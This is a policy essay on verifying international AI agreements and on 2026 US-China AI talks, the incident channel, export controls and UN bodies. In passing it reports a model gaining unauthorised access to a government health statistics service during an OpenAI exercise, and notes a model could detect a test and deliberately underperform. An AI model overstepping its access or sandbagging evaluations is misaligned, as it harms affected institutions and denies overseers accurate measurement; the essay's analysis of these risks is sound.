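American sceptics of global governance think a bad agreement would be worse than none, because it would restrain countries that keep their word and give an advantage to any that don't. It could also make the public feel safe while the danger remained. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues recount, the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

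Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, made a broader argument in June 2026, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Trump told reporters that winning the AI race would help deal with AI's risks. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this claim, because a team that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win.

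However, the lead that matters in that model is over the nearest competitor, which for a leading American company is another American company. Being months ahead of China does not give Anthropic or OpenAI time for precautions if only weeks separate the two. The government could create that time by requiring all American companies to slow down, but Trump has said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might not win the race, and that losing control of a superintelligence would be a disaster for the winner too.

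The think tank's argument is also about one country stopping alone, which few supporters of an agreement propose. The sceptics are right that a mutual promise can still leave one country stopping alone if the other cheats in secret. This risk is a good reason to reject a treaty nobody can check, but a weaker reason to reject every agreement, because negotiators can limit how much an honest country loses if the other cheats.

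In the worked example, that loss is *L*. Governments could reduce it by starting with light obligations, or by letting every member withdraw quickly once one is caught cheating. If *L* falls from 4 to 1 and nothing else changes, the agreement holds with up to nine states instead of five.

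## How rivals could check each other's compliance

A government that is thinking about breaking an agreement weighs what it would gain against the chance of getting caught. If the gain is *g*, the cost of getting caught is *c* and the chance of detection is *p*, it has reason to comply when

*p* × *c* ≥ *g*

If *g* is 4 and *c* is 10, *p* must be at least 0.4, so inspectors need to catch only 40% of violations. The required detection rate depends heavily on the penalty. If *c* rises to 20, a 20% chance of detection is enough, but if it falls to 4, detection must be certain. If members would do nothing about a violation, better monitoring won't make the agreement work.

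A country that cheats also chooses how to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the inspectors' job into four checks. They must confirm that declared work on AI chips happened as described, that the resulting models comply with the rules, that no undeclared work takes place in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden chips. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation inside a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a country that cheats will build a hidden one, so the relevant *p* is 0.2.

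Several weak methods together can make up for this. If six methods each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%.

### Why openness is risky

A country can usually prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries rarely do this because the access that would expose cheating also exposes secrets that a rival could use against them. A deal needs enough openness to reassure the rival, but not so much that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. For example, if a deal needs a 40% chance of detecting cheating, and inspectors can't get above 30% without entering secret military sites, no level of openness satisfies both sides.

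In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring gave away nothing useful, because they could then make inspections as thorough as necessary. They think Iraq is an example of monitoring giving away too much. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

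Checking compliance is harder when a weapon resembles civilian equipment or sits near other secrets, and both are true of AI. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a shopping assistant, and an inspector may need to test an AI laboratory's model weights, which are its most valuable secret. Because the weights can be copied as a file, a rival might steal them during an inspection, which it couldn't do with a missile.

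Some checks are much less intrusive than others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, that a person walking through a data centre sees little beyond the layout, equipment and cables. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from military sites so that inspectors can visit safely. The risk of exposing sensitive information rises sharply when inspectors try to find out what the chips have been computing.

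New technology won't necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if they also improve espionage. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, warns that rivals may also have less reason for restraint over AI than they had in the nuclear standoff. Some nuclear agreements relied on each side accepting that it was vulnerable, while an AI race might end in a lasting monopoly. In the detection condition, such a monopoly would make *g* very large.

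### How big a training run is

Most proposals for checking AI agreements focus on chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice:

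10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that about a thousand H100 chips draw a megawatt. At that rate, a run using 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 29 megawatts.

The leading runs are probably much larger by now. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If the leading runs took about 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2025 and growth has continued at that pace, they would take about 16 times as many at the end of 2026. A run that size would need about 460,000 of the same chips for 100 days and draw about 460 megawatts. Newer chips do more work each, so the number may be lower, but Baker and colleagues already put frontier development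 near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

A run that size would be hard to hide, but one of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier. It could use 29,000 chips, which is less than 1% of the nearly 4 million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. A cheat willing to wait about 19 months could use only 5,000. Rivals could therefore check a cap on the very largest runs much more easily than a ban on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

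### What each method can and can't find

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks advanced AI will most likely kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions. They estimate how long each method would take to develop and introduce, assuming that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of these estimates.

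| Method | What it observes | What it might give away | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Where the armed forces do their computing | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large buildings, heat and electricity use | Little that rivals can't already see | Now |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | The same as a registry, but less precisely | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
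| Devices attached to chips | Power use, or data passing between chips | Code and models, if someone tampers with the device | Several months (Harack and colleagues) to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Inspectors | The number of chips and signs of tampering | Anything secret kept nearby | Now |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run happened as described | Weights, code and data, unless the check is confidential | A few years (Harack and colleagues) |
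| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Trade secrets | Now |

Rivals could track each other's AI chips by requiring owners to declare them to a regulator and update the record at every sale. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced ones and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines those factories depend on. But companies have already bought millions of chips that nobody tracked centrally. A country could leave some of these off the register or smuggle in more. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips.

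**Satellites and power monitoring.** A government can use satellites and power monitoring without its rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists searching for the visual and thermal signs of unauthorised data centres as one such unilateral method. Scher and Thiergart think these searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A satellite can show that a building is large and hot, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Baker and colleagues treat satellites only as a supplement, because a country could build underground or underwater. But a country building underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, and that company's staff could reveal the project.

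To check a chip's location, a server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a government that extracts the key can have another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD alone. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

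**Devices attached to chips.** Engineers could instead fit existing chips with separate power meters, or with taps that record the data passing between them. Both governments would examine the design, and older factories could make the parts. Harack and colleagues think it might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install such devices. That seems optimistic, because precise checks might require millions of devices, one per chip, and each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't turned them into spying equipment. The Oxford researchers also write that the difficulty, cost and time of recording network traffic at scale remain open questions.

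Inspectors couldn't regularly examine millions of chips, but they could check a random sample. If someone has removed or altered one chip in every hundred, checking 51 chosen at random gives a 40% chance of finding at least one. Checking 300 raises that to 95%. These probabilities hardly change with the size of the data centre. But sampling can't find chips in a building the inspectors don't know about. An agreement could let them demand access to suspicious sites at short notice, though a country might use that right as a pretext to spy on something else.

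**Checks on declared training runs.** A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and hand over a hash of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from the copy's data, which reveals nothing useful about the data but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors could later choose parts of the run at random, repeat them and check whether the results were nearly the same. To keep the model secret, Harack and colleagues suggest repeating the training in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, and letting only the verdict leave the building.

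Inspectors would then add up the work. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available over 100 days. If its owner can account for 4 million of them, the remaining million is too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 2.9 million. But three data centres with the same gap would together have enough, so inspectors need to compare sites. A cheat might also invent records that pass the test without doing the declared work, and researchers haven't fully solved that problem.

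Limiting the connections between chips would make many of these checks unnecessary. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, groups of 128 chips have fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. The groups could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but they would exchange data too slowly to train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and switches, without reading any code.

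**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Training a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to work well. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be, and Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, because a government can choose loyal staff and keep witnesses away from inspectors. These doubts are most convincing for a secret state project in a country that punishes informants. AI may also leave fewer people who know enough to inform, as Anthropic's announcement about automated research suggests.

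Spies can catch some violations that other checks miss, but a government that catches a rival this way may not want to reveal how it found out. If it keeps quiet, the rival faces no penalty, and detection does little to deter the next violation.

Harack and colleagues judge that rivals could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That effort has barely begun. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant devices of this kind, and a further $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025.

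### What is hardest to see

Even good monitoring of chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in three years, and inspectors looking for the larger number would miss it. Nobody can see an improved algorithm from outside, and a company has good commercial reasons not to reveal one.

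A developer can also split a training run across several data centres, as Google has done with a Gemini model. Six sites with about 5,000 chips each could handle the run of 10²⁶ operations, and each would draw only 5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. That would raise the cost of an agreement and expose more businesses to inspection.

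Rules on training don't limit how intensively someone uses a model afterwards. Developers can now get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time, and they can run many copies at once to do research. The same chips can often both train and run models, so an operator that claims its data centre is serving customers might be training a new model. Even if the claim is true, the operator might be using an old model for something dangerous.

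Copied weights are even harder to track. A developer can show inspectors a model but can't easily prove that no other copy exists. Someone with a copy of a large open-weight model can modify it and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything the models do there. This could work only for closed models. Copies matter a great deal for biological weapons because someone seeking a model's advice needs very little computing power.

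### Rules on compute, behaviour and release

A limit on computing power is relatively easy to check, but it limits danger only crudely. A small model trained on hazardous data might give help with a pathogen that a much larger model would refuse to give. A rule on behaviour would address the danger directly by forbidding, for example, any model that gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon.

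To check that rule, inspectors would have to know they were testing the right model, since a developer could show them a weaker one. Chips with a secure area could help by confirming that the tested weights match the ones in use, without revealing the weights or the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a confidential test of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology. But current chips may not be secure enough to keep a hostile government out, and a model might still detect the test and deliberately perform below its ability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that AI is still improving faster than testers' ability to measure it, though a slowdown might let testers catch up.

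Model releases are the easiest thing to check because they are public. Rivals could therefore detect many violations of a rule against releasing untested models without inspectors. But for an open-weight model, discovery after release comes too late. The rule also wouldn't cover models that a company or an army kept for its own use.

These rules could work together. For the biological rule, counting chips would identify which models needed testing, and confidential tests would show which ones were dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of the model and of the developer's security and management for any development above a computing threshold. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. The existing network has no such power, and China isn't in it.

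Governments would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, until it covered computers too small and numerous to inspect. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to keep a given ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

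## The direct talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on any limit on AI that an inspector could check. Their direct talks have mostly been about whether to keep talking and how to warn each other when a model does something dangerous. Meanwhile, the United States has kept tightening its controls on the chips that Chinese developers want.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

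Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed their governments to talks on AI when they met in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, according to China-US Focus. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the round produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules.

The two sides wanted different things from Geneva. According to an essay published by Project Syndicate, the Americans saw the talks as a place to discuss threats, separate from the rest of the relationship, and raised concerns only about China's misuse of AI. That probably gave Beijing little reason to hurry back, since its main complaint was about chips. It also didn't help that the American delegates were technical experts and the Chinese delegates were diplomats. During talks with Jake Sullivan, Biden's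 national security adviser, the governments agreed to a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* reported, but two years passed without one.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but they did not say how either country would show that it was complying.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that the US had issued no similar statement and that China had given no date. But Scott Bessent, the US treasury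 secretary, counted the planned AI talks among the summit's most important achievements.

### New York and Washington

The talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, at a meeting mainly about trade. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round. Bessent said the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

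There are good reasons to attach AI to the trade talks, which already happen regularly and are run by people who can reach both leaders. But those people also negotiate over tariffs and farm goods, so a dispute over soybeans could delay a discussion of biological weapons.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg recounts that hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By the end of the visit, their governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

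### The September texts, line by line

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel, each only three sentences long.

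| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | Exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
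| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of any such agreement |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry didn't use it. Two days after its text came out, Guo still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

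The difference is mostly a matter of wording, because the Trump administration uses SI for AI in general. But it could cause trouble in the incident channel. An American official might think that an "SI incident" must involve a very capable model, while a Chinese official might count harmful political content as an AI incident, since China's safety reviews mainly concern content. Either government could then complain that the other had failed to send an alert, or had sent a pointless one.

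The dates differ too, so a session in October would have been consistent with the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first.

Neither text contains a promise that would be hard to keep. The two governments will "exchange views", which does not require them to agree on anything. They also expect different outcomes from the talks. Guo described the dialogue as a pathway to AI that benefits everyone and called for the UN to have a central role in governing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

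The Chinese statement also promised that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. However, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability between the two countries last longer. That seems right, provided officials do the work between summits.

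### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, although Trump had been rejecting guardrails in public. If officials did share testing methods, they would be discussing the kind of test that the biological rule requires.

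Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that both favored at least "minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In his speech to the summit, he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reported. Guardrails agreed between two countries may not count as "globalist", but it is unclear what Trump meant by the term.

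Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day on CNBC. As AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) recounts, he phrased it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

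The three versions would affect an army very differently, so it matters which one the leaders agreed on. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The first version would forbid this unless a person was involved in each choice. Under the second, it would depend on whether a single strike is "major". The third would allow it, because a human launched the operation. All three go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

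Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but the article does not mention military decisions, so it does not confirm his account. The details come from Bessent, an American minister, in a television interview.

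It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue session due in November. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there, so both governments could say they had kept to the timetable. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session between specialists, which would be needed to compare testing methods.

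Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to take up the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. They could also publish a text on military AI or announce a date for the dialogue, but probably separately from the other G20 members, because the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What happens after someone sends an alert

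The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, the accident would have exposed what the channel still lacks.

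Someone at OpenAI would have to notice the event and then tell the government. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, so Washington might have nothing to pass on for two weeks. An American official would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough for an alert. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents and of threats to national security, but neither government has published a threshold, so it isn't clear whether an intrusion that did no damage would count.

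If Chinese officials found the intrusion first, they would see someone breaking into a ministry from American servers, which could look like spying. According to CSIS, Trump said in May that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, who brought up American attacks on China in response. Chinese officials would therefore be somewhat suspicious of an alert that called the intrusion an accident, because a spy agency would give the same excuse. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

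Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline was a set of teleprinters. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed in a memorandum to install it.

| Question | AI incident channel | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| When should a government use it? | For AI incidents; no threshold announced | In an emergency; no further definition |
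| Who sends and receives? | The two governments; no office named | The heads of government, through terminals in both capitals |
| By what means? | Not announced | Teleprinters on a cable, with a radio link in reserve |
| What must the receiver do? | Not announced | Deliver the message promptly to its head of government |
| What happens after that? | Not announced | Left to the leaders |

The 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency either, but this mattered less because two leaders facing a nuclear crisis would know they were in one. AI incidents are more frequent and technical, and the first person to understand one is likely to be an engineer at a company. A better model may be the 1971 agreement in which the same two governments promised to notify each other immediately of certain accidents that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, because it specified what had to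 be reported. The two superpowers reached that agreement eight years after the hotline, and Washington and Beijing may not have that long, given the pace of AI development.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon.

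*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, describes more fully what the two governments would need. They would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review each incident together afterward. So far they have announced only that they will have a channel. The review would be especially useful in the case of the Chinese ministry, because American officials could support their claim of an accident with records of what the model did. They would have to share enough to be believed without revealing how the model works.

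The governments also need a reason to share bad news. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that an open-weight model it has released gives novices real help with a pathogen. An alert would let American officials prepare, but it would also give Washington an argument for banning Chinese models. Beijing might prefer to stay quiet and hope nobody else finds out. American officials would face a similar temptation with a model from an American company. It could help if both governments promised not to use alerts to justify trade restrictions, but a government that had just learned of a dangerous model would find that promise very hard to keep.

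### Export controls and quarrels over models

While planning the dialogue, both governments were preparing new restrictions on technology. The US requires companies to get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get this way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced tighter limits. They also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had let them use chips they couldn't import.

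Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. The curbs may also make a future agreement on computing power harder to check. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply of chips, although he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, Chinese developers will rely less on chips whose foreign makers could help count them.

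Bessent's Treasury leads the AI talks, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department controls these restrictions. According to AsiaOne, Bessent had spoken of differences between them over chips but played these down after Shenzhen. Chinese negotiators may reasonably wonder how much he can promise.

China is preparing its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that in October the commerce ministry had proposed limits on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the limits was to prevent misuse.

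The Chinese draft could help with the biological rule by letting Beijing ask for a test before a company sends a model abroad. But it would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption makes sense, but simpler licensing would weaken the check on new open models, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

The two countries also quarrel over AI models. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to take American developers' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

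Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems. He said the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defence. They used an open model from China instead, as Roytburg recounts. This makes it harder to treat Chinese models simply as weapons, though one company's experience doesn't show that open models are safer overall.

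### A narrow exchange, a bargain, or a cover

Supporters of a narrow technical exchange think the talks should avoid these quarrels. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short list of risks for the first meetings: models that help with hacking, models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would share how it tests for these risks and how it attacks models to find their weaknesses. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder progress.

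The Geneva meeting's drift into politics supports this approach. IAPS also argues that dialogues between the United States and China have lasted when the two sides met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and both gained something of practical value. But the proposed subjects are mostly American ones. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda of its own, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. Chinese officials who think the subjects serve American interests will not send their best specialists.

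A wider bargain that included chip exports would give Beijing more reason to take part, because looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in return for a pact on AI safety, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The trade talks would be a natural place for such a deal, because the same negotiators already exchange concessions there.

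The consultant Paul Triolo also criticises the tone of a policy memo from Anthropic, which calls for tighter controls along with deeper cooperation on safety. He argues that portraying Chinese progress as theft will make technical talks harder. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that looser controls would gain much in return. Chinese companies have not rushed to buy the H200, so Washington would probably have to offer better chips, which would also help China build more dangerous models. The exchange would also be lopsided, because the US could not take back chips it had sold, while China could abandon a safety promise at any time. A deal could reduce that risk by releasing chips in stages, each only after inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping its promise.

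Sceptics could argue that the talks are mainly a cover to let both leaders look responsible while their countries race. A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Trump agreed to guardrails without defining them, and his government tightened the chip controls just before he met Xi. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control allows Beijing to present itself as the responsible party. Tsinghua CISS does not call the talks a cover, but it warns that competition could overshadow them unless both governments act more consistently with their stated aims.

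The incident channel fits this view less well. American officials proposed it in New York before the summit, while Trump was telling the public that no guardrails were necessary. A politician seeking public approval would more likely have called for guardrails in public and proposed none in the talks. Both governments also have a selfish interest in the channel, since neither wants to retaliate for an accident it mistook for an attack.

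Small administrative steps are the easiest way to judge the talks. The United States and China could each name an office to receive alerts, staff it around the clock and send a test message, without giving up any chips or secrets. If they haven't done this after their leaders have met a few more times, the sceptics' explanation will be more convincing.

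## The United Nations, the G7 and China's own organisation

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. They can take their concerns about AI to the United Nations, or to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states agreed to found in July 2026. A few can also use the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU takes part. All three routes led to meetings on AI within about six weeks last summer. These bodies offer their members very different things, but none of them can make a company test a model for biological risk.

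### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on 26 August 2025 in its resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society.

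The secretary-general recommends 40 people for the panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them. By the panel's own estimate, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The nationality limit makes the panel more credible to everyone else, but it gives the two countries that would have to apply a safety rule little stake in the findings.

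The United States opposed the panel, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the first members, whom the Assembly appointed by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to the Associated Press. China voted in favour, as did many American allies. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the others could set up a panel without American consent, but they can't use a resolution to compel American companies to act.

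Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the international scientific report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first report, published in July, covers more ground than the international scientific report, including culture, child safety and human rights. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

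The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. But Bengio said in an interview published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued that the panel's preliminary report did not establish its independence.

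The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at Palexpo in Geneva, where Switzerland will hold the next AI summit. It was the first international meeting on AI to bring all 193 UN members together. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of its four themes. António Guterres, the secretary-general, proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Governments did not turn these proposals into obligations.

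The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is understandable, since most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, and a country without trained staff couldn't run a biological test. But it suggests that safety tests will not be the first item if the Dialogue ever negotiates something.

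The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. China sent a large delegation to Geneva that week, mainly for AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials and executives pitching open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia in a windowless room below the main stage. The heads of the leading American laboratories did not attend, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

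At the same summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Since the network of AI safety institutes has no Chinese member, the invitation could be useful for sharing the less sensitive parts of a biological test, such as how to score answers.

Rival powers have agreed on technical rules at the UN before. Capelouto recounts that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving and that all the major car-making powers backed them. The comparison is encouraging but not very close. A government can stop a carmaker from selling cars that break the rules, but people can still download an open-weight model in a country that has banned it.

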